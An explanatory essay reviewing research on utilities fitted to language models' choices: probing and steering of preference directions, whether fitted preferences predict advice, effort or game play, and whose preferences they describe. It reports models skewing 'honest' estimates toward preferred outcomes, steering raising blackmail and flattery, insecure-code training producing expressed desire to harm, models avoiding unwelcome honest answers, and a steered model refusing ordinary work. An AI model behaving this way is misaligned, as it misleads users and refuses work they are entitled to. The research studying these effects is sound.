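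Another experiment helps explain the difference between layers. Gilg and colleagues ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of the user's message from one run into the other. Copying them at all layers switched the model's choice in 57% of cases. Copying them at a single layer could also switch the choice, for layers from about 25 to 34. In a smaller set of cases, copying switched the choice 84% of the time, and it still did so 31% of the time when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks.

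The copied activations therefore seem to encode partly a position, such as "pick the second one", and partly the identity of the task. Gilg and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model evaluates the tasks while it processes their descriptions, then stores its decision at the end of the message. If so, the model does roughly what the internal-value reading requires, which is to evaluate each option before choosing and to choose partly because of that evaluation.

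However, steering shows how the model responds when its activations are changed, which may not be how it normally chooses. To test whether Gemma's choices depend on the direction, Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations at every token. The model's usual choice stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs, even when they removed the direction at layer 23. Removing a random direction changed more choices.

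They offer two explanations. The model may spread its evaluation over many directions and not need any one of them, or one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a part of the activations to matter. Either way, the steering result can't show that Gemma's choices normally depend on this direction.

Several directions in the model can predict its utilities. When Gilg and colleagues removed the first direction and trained a new probe on what remained, the new probe predicted utilities on familiar topics almost as well, and so did later ones. Their accuracy collapsed on unseen topics, probably because they had picked up facts about particular topics. But a second direction was about as good as the first at predicting the utilities of characters, so even the information that generalises doesn't all lie along one line. The latest version of the paper therefore claims that a direction with these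 properties exists, but not that it is unique.

The biggest gap in the evidence is on Qwen, where the probe was accurate but steering along its direction barely changed choices. At Qwen's best layer, the probe predicted utilities with a correlation of 0.946, higher than at the layer where steering worked on Gemma. Steering at that Qwen layer moved choices by 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma, and steering up to 40 times as strong did little more. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. Other researchers have found that simple steering works poorly on such models, so a better method might succeed.

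Steering can also succeed with a direction that doesn't represent value. If a model prefers mathematical tasks, making a task look more mathematical should make the model more likely to choose it. A "mathematics" direction might therefore pass the steering test, but it would fail on other topics and wouldn't reverse when the model adopted a character who hates mathematics. This is why the three tests are most informative together. Gemma is the only model in which a direction has passed versions of all three, and only for tasks. Mazeika and colleagues did not steer with their 2025 probes, so this evidence doesn't yet extend to the 500 outcomes.

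### Value, assent or general positivity

Something inside Gemma tracks the model's preferences and can change its choices. It may represent value, but it could instead represent assent (a readiness to say yes) or a general impression that something is positive.

The preference direction also separates true statements from false ones, although Gilg and colleagues trained it only on tasks. A random true statement would outscore a random false one about 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Qwen, if the scores follow bell curves. The direction may represent assent. But developers train the Assistant to be honest, and a preference for saying true things would produce the same result in the version of the test where the prompt asked the model to say the statement. On Gemma, the gap reversed when the model played a compulsive liar, so the direction can't simply represent truth.

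Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a direction that looks more like assent. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and found the direction along which its activations varied most just before it answered. Positions along this direction correlated with the model's answers at 0.892. They called it the valence-assent axis because two other kinds of judgment also lined up with it, at 0.964 for whether words were positive or negative and 0.995 for whether statements such as "a comes before b" were right.

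The model presumably does not value alphabetical order. The tasks may instead share a readiness to answer affirmatively, since in each one the model is about to give either an affirmative answer ("support", "positive" or "right") or a negative one ("oppose", "negative" or "wrong"). The correlations also overstate how similar the directions are. If statements fall into two tight clusters, any two directions that separate the clusters will order the statements in nearly the same way, even if the directions are far from parallel.

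When Lu and colleagues steered the model along the axis towards a wrong answer, it often produced reasons to match. For example, it justified the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary by saying that "i" comes before "h". Steering affected factual and moral judgments in all eight models they tested. It also made the model choose "correct" over "incorrect" but did not affect its choice between "apple" and "banana". A model could prefer apples to bananas even though neither word is obviously more positive, so these results suggest that the axis represents positivity or assent rather than value.

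Assent explains Gilg's direction less completely than it explains this axis. The probe was trained on activations for single tasks, when the model hadn't been asked a yes-or-no question, so the closest thing to assent would be willingness to do the task, with refusals at the other end. But the direction barely changed when Gilg and colleagues retrained the probe without the main collection of harmful requests (the cosine similarity was 0.959, where 1 means identical). At strong positive settings, the model also began to turn down ordinary work that it described as beneath it.

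General positivity is harder to rule out. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while it processed stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. As Williams describes the study, they computed a direction for each emotion by subtracting the average activations for the other emotions from its own. The emotions varied mainly along one line, and their positions on it correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Steering the model toward "desperate" led to more blackmail in a test scenario, and steering it toward "loving" led to more flattery. The group also reports that the emotion directions influence the model's preferences.

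The same directions applied to the Assistant, the user and fictional characters. A model needs something like these directions to write a story in which one person is delighted and another is afraid. It could also use them to estimate which options would go well, without having a separate evaluation of its own.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether such positivity affects choices when nothing in the text reveals it. Models wrote short passages about two imaginary zones with meaningless names. Berg and Kaiser then had the model reprocess the same passages while they added a positive or negative direction to the activations for one zone. They had computed this direction from descriptions of moods such as serenity and dread, not from choices. They then turned this steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in. In five of seven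 models, the choice shifted towards a positively steered zone and away from a negatively steered one, even though the text was the same.

The effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit. The model's predictions about a third person, who had never been to either zone, shifted just as much. The added positivity therefore seems to work like a good reputation for the zone, relevant to anyone choosing. Similarly, "You adore cheese" in the cheese experiments may give cheese a good reputation for the rest of the conversation.

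One of the two exceptions was Gemma-3-27B, whose task choices Gilg and colleagues could control almost completely. Either the preference and mood directions differ in this model, or the difference in method affects the results. In OLMo-2-32B, Berg and Kaiser found almost no effect after pretraining and a small one after the first stage of post-training. The effect appeared mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Pretraining may supply the distinction between good and bad, and post-training may then connect it to the model's choices.

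Williams argues that existing experiments don't separate pleasant or unpleasant states from preferences, value judgments, descriptions of other people's feelings and role-play. The evil character is the best case against plain positivity, because descriptions of cruelty remain unpleasant whoever speaks them, yet their scores rose above those of benign requests. That result comes from one model at one position. Sentences on which the three explanations disagree would be a cleaner test. The table assumes a model that prefers a world without smallpox and wants torturers to go to prison:

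| Pair of sentences | If the direction represents value | If it represents assent | If it represents positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Smallpox killed millions" / "Smallpox never killed anyone" | Second scores higher | First scores higher | Second scores higher |
| "A torturer goes to prison" / "A torturer enjoys a happy retirement" | First scores higher | No clear difference | Second scores higher |
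| "A comes before B" / "B comes before A" | No difference | First scores higher | No difference |

Lu's and Gilg's studies both include Llama 3.1 8B, so researchers could compute both directions in that model and score sentences like these on each. A mixed result would not be surprising, because people usually write approvingly about what is good, true and pleasant all at once, and training on their writing may never have required the model to separate the three completely.

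## Whether fitted utilities predict what models do elsewhere

If someone tells a pollster that they care about malaria, but never gives, votes or works any differently because of it, the poll tells us little about their values. Likewise, utilities fitted to a language model's choices tell us little about its values if they don't predict what it does elsewhere. The steering experiments don't show that they do, because they tested the model with another forced choice.

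Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from behaviour. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. The utilities fitted in 2025 are closer to stated preferences, even though they come from choices, because a model that picks a kayak over $10 receives neither. Researchers have to test separately whether the utilities predict each other kind of behaviour.

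### Open questions

Mazeika and colleagues ran an early test of this kind. They asked models questions that call for a free-text answer, such as which one painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire, and checked how often the model named the option it assigned the highest utility. This share grew with model scale and passed 60% in the largest models. They took this as a sign that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions.

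A score of 60% is well above chance if a question has many possible answers, and it may understate how closely the model's answers follow its utilities. When two paintings are nearly tied for first place, a model that follows its utilities with a little noise will name the top one only about half the time. The result is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on having to answer "A" or "B".

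However, the new question is very similar to the old one. Both ask the model what it would pick from the same set of things, and neither answer has consequences. A model trained on far more praise of one painting than of the others will probably favour it in both formats. Such associations could produce both the utilities and the free-text answers, so the agreement doesn't show that the utilities guide those answers.

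### Rewards for good writing

A June 2026 study by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used a test much less like the questionnaire. They fitted utilities that predicted seven models' choices with 94.4% held-out accuracy, then offered the outcomes as rewards for good work. For example, they told a model that if its essay won a competition, a sponsor would fund an intervention that would save 1,000 people of a given religion from terminal illness.

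Each model wrote one essay for a reward from the top third of its own ranking and one for a reward from the bottom third, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Zhou and Ackerman repeated this with grant-proposal abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese, for a total of 8,400 pairs of texts. Three other language models judged each pair in both orders without seeing the rewards.

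The panel of judges reached no verdict on 54% of the pairs. In the others, the text written for the preferred reward won 51.2% of the time, which is not distinguishable from an even split. The preferred reward had no clear positive effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

This result would mean little if the models couldn't write any better or the judges couldn't tell. Zhou and Ackerman therefore made other changes to the prompts and used the same tasks and judging procedure:

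| Text | Compared with | Average share of wins, without ties (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reward | Dispreferred reward | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| Model told it is "world-class" at the task | Model told it is "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Harmful cause as the reward | No reward | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

The plea for effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. It made incident reports 66 words longer on average, while a preferred reward added fewer than two words. The plea's figure of 76.8% is 26.8 percentage points above an even split, while even the top of the interval for rewards, 53.6%, is only 3.6 points above.

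Several further checks also found no effect. Preferred rewards did no better than a fixed reward of funding for a children's hospital (48.6%). Letting the models reason before writing made no difference on essays, the only task on which Zhou and Ackerman tried it. On a coding test, models solved 57.7% of problems with a preferred reward, 59.5% with a dispreferred one and 57.3% with no reward.

A few results weakly suggest a small effect. Grant abstracts for preferred rewards won 53.8% of the time and were about five words longer. The tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps also had the highest win rate, at 57.3%. That result is borderline after accounting for the ten groups compared, and across all pairs a larger gap did not reliably raise the win rate. Any improvement in writing from preferred rewards is probably too small to matter much in practice.

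### Whether the promise should have worked

One objection is that the models may not have believed the promise. A model has no evidence that the sponsor exists, and a person who doubted the sponsor would ignore the reward too. The models did process this part of the prompt, since they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. But a harmful cause could make a model hesitant even if it doesn't believe the sponsor will pay.

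This objection also applies to the original questionnaire. A model has no more reason to think that answering "B" will cure a sick child than to think that a sponsor will pay for a good essay. If disbelief explains why the reward had no effect, the fitted utilities describe what models pick when they think nothing is at stake. We would still need evidence about what they do when something is at stake.

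Another objection is that a good assistant should ignore the reward, so equal effort doesn't show that it has no preferences. We expect a surgeon to operate as carefully on a patient she dislikes as on a friend. This is a reasonable defence of a model that always does its best, but these models weren't doing their best, because a plea for effort made their work much better. A model that cared about 1,000 lives, and was told that they depended on the quality of its essay, had a reason to make the same improvement without being asked. It may not have known that it could, since a model writing a single essay can't compare it with the one it would have written after a plea.

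The model also sees both outcomes in the questionnaire's forced choices but only one in the competition, and this difference may matter more. Saving one person is clearly worse than saving 1,000 when the two appear side by side, but it is still an excellent reason to write a good essay. Many of the "dispreferred" rewards were similarly good outcomes. The political policies are an exception, because most models' lowest-ranked policies included some they would probably oppose outright, such as a nationwide ban on abortion. Larger utility gaps didn't reliably improve the writing there either.

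The harmful causes are an exception to the null result. The models did worse work for them, as utilities would predict, since any model would presumably rank these causes near the bottom. But Zhou and Ackerman didn't fit utilities to them, and chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Either very bad outcomes reduce effort and moderately bad ones don't, or the habit of refusing harmful requests affects the writing. The lack of an effect for disliked policies makes the second explanation more likely.

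### Advice, refusals and test scores

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied a wider range of behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models from two unnamed developers on their preferences among 72 potential donation recipients. They asked each model which recipient it preferred in every possible pair and computed Elo ratings from the answers. They also had the models rank 36 of the recipients directly, and these rankings correlated with the Elo rankings at 0.91 to 0.92.

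They then tested the models in separate conversations, with no instruction to act on their preferences:

| Behaviour | Correlation with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refusing to give donation advice (more often for less-preferred entities) | 0.57 to 0.83 in all five |
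| Accuracy on reading questions, where right answers earn the entity money | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, −0.24 in one, none in two |

The advice follows the preferences almost perfectly, but the two questions are similar, since "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" both invite a judgement about which entity is better. Slama and colleagues also told the models that they understood the decision was subjective, which reduced refusals but may have encouraged the models to give their own opinion. Still, real users do ask for advice, and the questionnaire predicted it very well.

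The refusals are more surprising, because a model that declines to answer isn't expressing a preference. Slama and colleagues repeated each question up to 100 times until they got a usable answer and counted the attempts. The models' reasons for refusing also changed. In three models, 27% to 30% of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of entities appealed to neutrality, compared with 1% to 2% for the most-preferred quarter. With favoured entities, the models nearly always said that the choice was personal. A refusal that appeals to neutrality may therefore hint at the model's ranking.

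Controversy could explain much of this pattern. Developers train models to be careful around divisive organisations, and this training might lead a model both to rank such organisations low and to avoid discussing them. In that case, the preference would predict the refusal without causing it.

On the reading questions, the model with a correlation of 0.64 answered 88.9% correctly for its least-preferred entities and 89.5% for its most-preferred ones, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation can be high despite this small difference because it measures how regularly accuracy rises along the ranking, and with thousands of questions per entity, even a tiny rise can be regular. One of the other models tended to do slightly better for entities it preferred less.

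Slama and colleagues also gave the models longer tasks that required tools, taken from GAIA, a general-assistant test, and Cybench, a hacking test. Success rates did not differ significantly between each model's five most-preferred and five least-preferred entities. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence. Each group of five had 1,325 attempts on GAIA and 400 on Cybench. If the attempts were independent and about half succeeded, a difference would need to be about 4 percentage points on GAIA and 7 on Cybench to be statistically significant. An effect as small as the one on the reading questions would be too small to detect.

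They offer two explanations for why preferences predict advice much better than performance. Training models to be helpful may suppress preferences during tasks, in which case the preferences could reappear in ambiguous situations or in models with less of this training. Alternatively, the preferences may be learned associations that produce a consistent ranking but have little influence on anything else. The writing study counts somewhat against the first explanation, because a plea for effort shouldn't have improved the models' work so much if training had already pushed them to do their best whatever the reward.

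### Estimates, random picks and failed payments

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which a model's values influence an answer that shouldn't depend on them. They either asked models to rate things from 0 to 100 or inferred the values from the behaviour itself, rather than fitting utilities to choices between outcomes.

In one test, a user asks a model to estimate the total number of spots on the world's giraffes and mentions a bet with a friend. If the estimate is above a threshold, a donation goes to a good cause. Otherwise, it goes to a bad one. The two causes are swapped in half the cases. The threshold is the model's median estimate when the user doesn't mention a bet, so an unbiased model's estimates should send the donation to the good cause about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates did so about 90% of the time,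 and GPT-5.6's did so about 58% of the time.

The models' reasoning shows how this can happen. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6's estimate had to be below 40 million to trigger the good donation. It first estimated 54 million, then revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while writing that it was giving its honest best guess.

This is a large effect on an answer that the user wanted to be accurate, but it is weaker evidence about fitted utilities than it seems. Betley and colleagues inferred the preference for good causes from the same estimates it is supposed to explain. The effect was about as large when the only thing at stake was whether the user and their friend had to run 200 metres naked. The models seem to favour whichever result sounds better, which they could do without a ranking like the 2025 one.

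Another of their tests measured preferences separately, by having models rate 100 leisure activities, such as climbing a mountain or going to a nightclub. In new conversations, a group of friends asked the models to pick one of two activities completely at random. GPT-5.5 more often picked the activities it had rated higher, and the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82.

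Giving models a source of randomness reduced the bias. The correlation fell to 0.53 with a tool that returned the current time, and to 0.14 with a coin-flip tool. The clock helped less because a model could read the time first and then decide which option an even number stood for. Claude Opus 4.7, which preferred the mountain to the nightclub, picked whichever rule selected the mountain. With maximum reasoning, however, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias even without tools.

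The preference ratings may partly reflect what the model thinks is good for the friends. When Betley and colleagues asked for ratings of what would be good for them, these welfare ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with GPT-5.5's picks, almost as high as that of the preference ratings. When they controlled for each kind of rating in turn, preference ratings usually predicted the picks better, but welfare ratings were the better predictor for Claude Opus 4.8 without tools. Some of the "random" picks could therefore be unrequested advice.

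An exploratory experiment came closest to measuring effort. Betley and colleagues asked models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient using a tool that always failed, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. In a separate question, they asked how much the model would like each recipient to receive a donation. The correlation between liking and persistence was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With at most 17 recipients, a correlation must be at least about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the result is fairly clear for Claude, borderline for GPT-5.5 and inconclusive for Gemini.

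Claude and Gemini made the most attempts when they could choose the recipient themselves. They made fewer when the user named one of the same recipients, so their preference for the recipient can't fully explain the difference.

### Picking an outcome and working for one

Preferences changed the giraffe estimates a great deal but barely affected the essays. Part of the reason may be that the giraffe question is effectively a forced choice. The prompt gives both outcomes and a rule that assigns any number to one of them, so a model that answers 36 million instead of 41 million has picked the good cause. The two leisure activities also appear side by side. In the essay competition, the prompt gives only one outcome, and no particular sentence secures it. To act on its preference, the model would have to infer that better writing makes the outcome more likely and then keep up the extra effort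 throughout the essay.

In the bitcoin experiment, the model's persistence is still a series of simple choices, even though the model sees a single recipient and the measure is effort. After each failure, the model has to either try again or stop. An essay has no comparable point at which the model decides whether to continue on behalf of the people it might save.

Other differences between the studies could matter. A good cause and a bad cause are further apart than most pairs of rewards in the writing study. An estimate of giraffe spots is hard to check, which leaves room for bias that a reading question doesn't. Betley and colleagues tested the leading models of mid-2026, which Zhou and Ackerman left out because of their cost. The choice of models can't be the only reason the results differ, because Slama and colleagues tested leading models of their time and found little or no effect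 on performance.

Researchers could test whether seeing both outcomes is what matters by putting both in the essay prompt, with one funded if the essay wins and the other if it loses. If the writing still didn't improve for the preferred outcome, the explanation would have to be that models don't turn a preference into sustained effort.

There is more evidence that preferences affect which task a model takes on. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the task they chose. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetising words, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, even if it would help the user. These preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. They affected real behaviour, but only through the choice of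 task.

### From questionnaires to games

A study from October 2026 suggests that fitted utilities do not predict every choice between clearly described options. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared the preferences that three open models expressed in questionnaires with those that best explained their moves in games.

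The questionnaires consisted of 15 sets of choices, mostly adapted from economics and psychology. In some, the model divided money between itself and someone else. In others, it could give up money for an environmental cause, such as retiring permits to emit carbon. The games lasted one to five rounds, and the model's partner followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and picked a number from 0 to 10. This number determined how many tokens they contributed to a public good in one game, how much they contributed to preventing a shared loss in another, and how heavily they exploited a shared resource in the third.

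Abels and colleagues described the choices in both settings with the same utility function, which, apart from a scale factor, is

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

X is the model's own payoff, Y is its partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The utility function gives money, inequality and the environment the weights m, q and e, and a is the share of m that goes to the partner's payoff.

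Suppose that each token a player contributes to the public good returns 0.5 tokens to that player, a net loss of 0.5, and gives 0.8 to the partner. If a is 0.5 and the model's utility depends only on money, its utility rises by 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.15 per token, so it should contribute everything. If a is 0, its utility falls by 0.5 per token, so it should contribute nothing.

In the questionnaires, a was about 0.5 for all three models, as if they cared equally about both players' money, but it was close to 0 in every game. The weight on the environment was also high in the questionnaires and much lower in the games, reaching about zero in the resource game.

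Poor planning can't fully explain the gap, because the models earned more for themselves than the questionnaire fit predicted in the last round of every game, when there was nothing left to plan for. The fits also allowed for random errors.

The models' behaviour followed some stable pattern from game to game, but it wasn't what the questionnaires had measured. In another part of the study, Abels and colleagues told the models which outcomes to prioritise. They then fitted preferences and decision habits to one game and used them to predict moves in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as assuming that the model would play optimally for the priorities it had been given.

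A likely reason is that the two settings call for different kinds of behaviour. People usually write about games as contests where players try to earn as much as they can, while a question about sharing money with a stranger can read like a test of decency. The environment is also represented by real causes in the questionnaires but by abstract units in the games. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so another wording might have narrowed the gap.

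A model could have internal values that don't show in every situation, just as a kind person will still take your queen in chess. But then a utility function has to specify the situations it covers. The medical decisions raised the same problem, because the utilities that best explained them changed when models saw their own probability estimates.

So far, fitted utilities seem to predict a model's advice about the things being ranked, its willingness to discuss them, and some of its choices when it can see which answer leads to which outcome. They mostly don't predict the quality of its work, where the measured effects are tiny or absent. If a model values lives unequally, its advice on where a charity should spend money is therefore a greater concern than the possibility that it writes slightly worse grant proposals for people it ranks low.

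## Whose preferences the fitted utility describes

Even if a fitted utility function predicted everything a language model did, we would still have to ask whose preferences it described. They could belong to the network itself (the weights and the computation they carry out) or to the character the network plays, which by default is the Assistant. They could also belong to the people who wrote the training text, whose preferences the network has learned to reproduce.

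### One network, many utility functions

One network can produce several utility functions. In the 2025 study, Mazeika and colleagues put a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" before the usual forced-choice question and had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 politicians and party averages. They fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who is also on the American left, and at 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump.

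The weights stayed the same and only the opening instruction changed. The Sanders utilities therefore don't show that Llama shares Sanders's preferences. A good fit shows that the answers were consistent, and a model playing a character well also gives consistent answers. The Assistant's utilities could fit well for the same reason, so a good fit alone can't show that they describe the network's own preferences.

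Asking a model for its preferences without assigning it a persona may not reveal values of its own, because developers have already trained it to answer as the Assistant. That training works much like a permanent version of the prompt "You are Joe Biden". A defender of internal values can reply that people imitate each other too. A comedian who impersonates Trump still has her own politics, which we can learn by asking her off stage, and on this view a model is off stage when no one has told it to be anybody. But the comedian had opinions before she learned the impression. Before post-training, the network could continue a text by almost anyone, and it is hard to say which of those voices, if any, was its own.

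### The Assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, develops this idea into a general account of AI assistants. In pretraining, the network learns to simulate many characters, because predicting a story or an online argument requires some model of what the people in it want. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant. The paper compares the network to an author. It makes sense to ask what a character in a novel wants, even if it is unclear whether the process that wrote the novel wants anything. On this account, the fitted utilities describe the Assistant's preferences.

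Some of the best evidence comes from training that had unexpected side effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The results seem to differ because writing insecure code implies malice unless someone asked for it, in which case it implies obedience. We would expect this if training changes the network's picture of a character.

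Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character explains all of the model's behavior. The network could be anything from an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes to something like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. In one experiment that bears on this, they wrote the beginning of a user's message in which the user flips a coin to decide which task Claude Sonnet 4.5 should do. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, one of Claude's most preferred tasks, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply, one of its least preferred. They stopped the message just before the result and let Claude continue it.

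Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It favored the better-liked task across 50 versions, including ones that swapped heads and tails. The pretrained model behind Claude typically gave heads and tails about equal probability.

The Assistant's preferences affected text that was supposed to be the user's. A pure simulator should have given heads and tails equal probability. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may affect whatever the network writes. Or post-training may simply make the network avoid any text that leads towards serious harm. Claude also changed the subject when given the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or Assistant in the text. Repeating the coin flip with two harmless tasks, one that Claude likes and one that it finds tedious, would help distinguish a general preference from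 an aversion to harm.

A fitted utility might also not describe any single character's preferences. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that usually plays Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, but switches to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, when someone asks about the 2024 Olympics. Neither character lies, but the system as a whole conceals information it contains. A network could similarly answer questions about money as one character and questions about deaths as another. One utility function might fit the combined answers quite well without describing either character.

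### Why larger models agree with each other

Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities of every pair of models and found that the utilities become more alike as the models' MMLU scores rise, including across model families. They call this utility convergence and suggest that the main cause is pretraining on overlapping data. If so, the preferences come largely from the people who wrote that data.

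Falling noise could explain some of the trend, since two models with identical underlying utilities would correlate at only 0.5 if half the variance in each fit were error. Similar post-training could also contribute, because developers reward many of the same qualities, such as helpfulness and avoiding harm. This could produce similar rankings even in models pretrained on different data.

Larger networks may also be better at playing the same character, which would make their answers more alike, just as two skilled impressionists imitating the same person sound more alike than two poor ones. Pretraining data now includes text about earlier chatbots, so networks from different developers may learn much the same idea of how an AI assistant behaves.

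Researchers could compare these explanations by fitting utilities before post-training. If larger pretrained models already agree more with each other, similar post-training can't be the whole cause. Researchers could also tell models from several developers to play Sanders. If the larger models' versions of Sanders agree more closely, some of the convergence between Assistants probably comes from better acting.

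Even if the preferences come from the training text, they needn't belong to its writers. People learn many of their values from parents and teachers, and we still call those values their own. The fitted utilities also don't resemble those of an average writer. Mazeika and colleagues mapped models and simulated politicians by their utilities for 150 US policies. The politicians spread out from left to right, while most models clustered together. This is consistent with earlier reports that models lean left. The people who wrote the training text surely disagree as much as politicians do, so the choice of text, post-training or both must have favoured some of their views over others.

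### Rewriting the utilities

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's utilities with those of a citizen assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to deliberate on public questions. They simulated the assembly. For each of 12,746 questions, Llama 3.3 70B answered as six Americans, with ages, jobs, incomes and home states taken from census data and a political party assigned at random. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on four-fifths of the questions. If p is the share of the six citizens who chose option A, the training minimised

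L = −p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B)

where P(A) and P(B) are the model's probabilities for the two letters. This is smallest when P(A) = p, so if four of the six citizens chose A, training pushed the model towards a 67% probability of "A".

On the remaining questions, the model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The questions covered only 373 outcomes, so each appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The model evidently learned a ranking it could apply to new pairs, but the test is weak evidence of how it would rank new outcomes.

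It's less clear that the model's values changed. Training introduced the new preferences only through the letters "A" and "B", and it also penalised changes to the model's activations on ordinary instructions. That penalty protects the model's general abilities, but it may also keep the new preferences from affecting anything outside the questionnaire.

One check used free-text answers to open questions instead of letter choices. The model named its highest-utility option in 36.6% of these questions before training and 30.0% afterwards, which Mazeika and colleagues take as a sign that it still uses its utilities. If training had changed only the letter choices, the free-text answers should match the new utilities less often than they matched the old ones, perhaps much less. But the old and new rankings overlap a lot, as the initial agreement of 73.2% shows, so unchanged answers might also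 have scored close to 30%. Scoring the old free-text answers against the new utilities would show how much the answers changed.

The persona selection model gives some reason to expect a broader change. The training questions asked what the model itself would prefer and didn't mention citizens, so the answers implied that the Assistant holds these views. If the questions had asked what a typical American would prefer, the model might have learned only to predict Americans' preferences.

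In either case, the new preferences were one network's predictions of how Americans would answer. They also depended on its instructions, which told it not to make Democrats far left or Republicans moderate. This may account for some of the reduction in political bias that Mazeika and colleagues report.

Preferences can also shift without retraining. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), at the US Federal Reserve, had models divide money between themselves and someone else. Most models favoured equal splits. The researchers described the choices with a utility function devised by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which subtracts a penalty for inequality from a player's own payoff. For a player who receives x and leaves a smaller amount y, it is

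U = x − β(x − y)

With $10 to divide, keeping everything has a utility of 10 − 10β, and an equal split has a utility of 5. The player therefore shares equally if β is above 0.5. The models were more averse to inequality than people in similar experiments.

Hiding the social context and steering activations with learned control vectors both made the models take more for themselves. Giving the models personas had less effect. In a more complex task where the models accepted or rejected job offers, some models' choices suggested inconsistent preferences, and steering was less reliable.

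The effect of hiding the social context isn't strong evidence that values changed, because fairness matters only if there is someone to be fair to. The weak effect of personas is more interesting, because if the preferences belonged entirely to the character, changing the character should have a large effect, as it did with the politicians. The effect may be weak because many descriptions of a person imply little about how they would split $10, whereas "You are Donald Trump" implies a great deal about policy. Or post-training may have made equal sharing a habit that persists across characters.

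### Which mind would have the preferences

The same character can appear in millions of conversations at once, so it is not obviously the owner of the preferences that the fitted utility describes. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2026), argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had the desire, whether or not it really does. He identifies these agents with threads of conversation rather than models or hardware, because a model is an abstract function that behaves very differently in different contexts, and a single conversation may run on several servers.

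Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account concentrates on the mechanics of conversations and leaves out experience. That omission may be an advantage for a study of preferences, because we can ask whether a thread's behaviour fits a set of quasi-desires without first deciding whether the thread feels anything.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, defend a similar view, on which the candidate is a virtual instance, meaning one model's processing of one conversation. They disagree with Chalmers about conversations that switch models partway through. They think a switch of models probably means a switch of minds, because the new model has to read the transcript from the start and doesn't have the old one's activations. For example, when Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", its activations represented the word "rabbit"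 before the line began. A different model taking over after the first two words might plan to end the line on "habit".

On both views, the 2025 utilities combine answers from many quasi-agents, because Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation. Each model's fit draws on about 180,000 answers. If every conversation has its own quasi-agent, each agent answered only one question, and none expressed a full ranking. The fitted utility may describe these agents very well as a group, but it can't show that any one of them has transitive preferences. Researchers could ask one instance many questions, but it could then stay consistent by rereading its earlier answers.

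Beckmann and Butlin also describe the model-persona view, which suits the fitted utilities better. On this view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produces behaviour whenever the model plays a particular character. All 180,000 answers would then come from one mind, the Assistant in that model. They support this view with the case of a user who grows attached to a character called Aura, loses the account, and coaxes the same model into being Aura again. It's natural to say the user has, to some extent, got Aura back.

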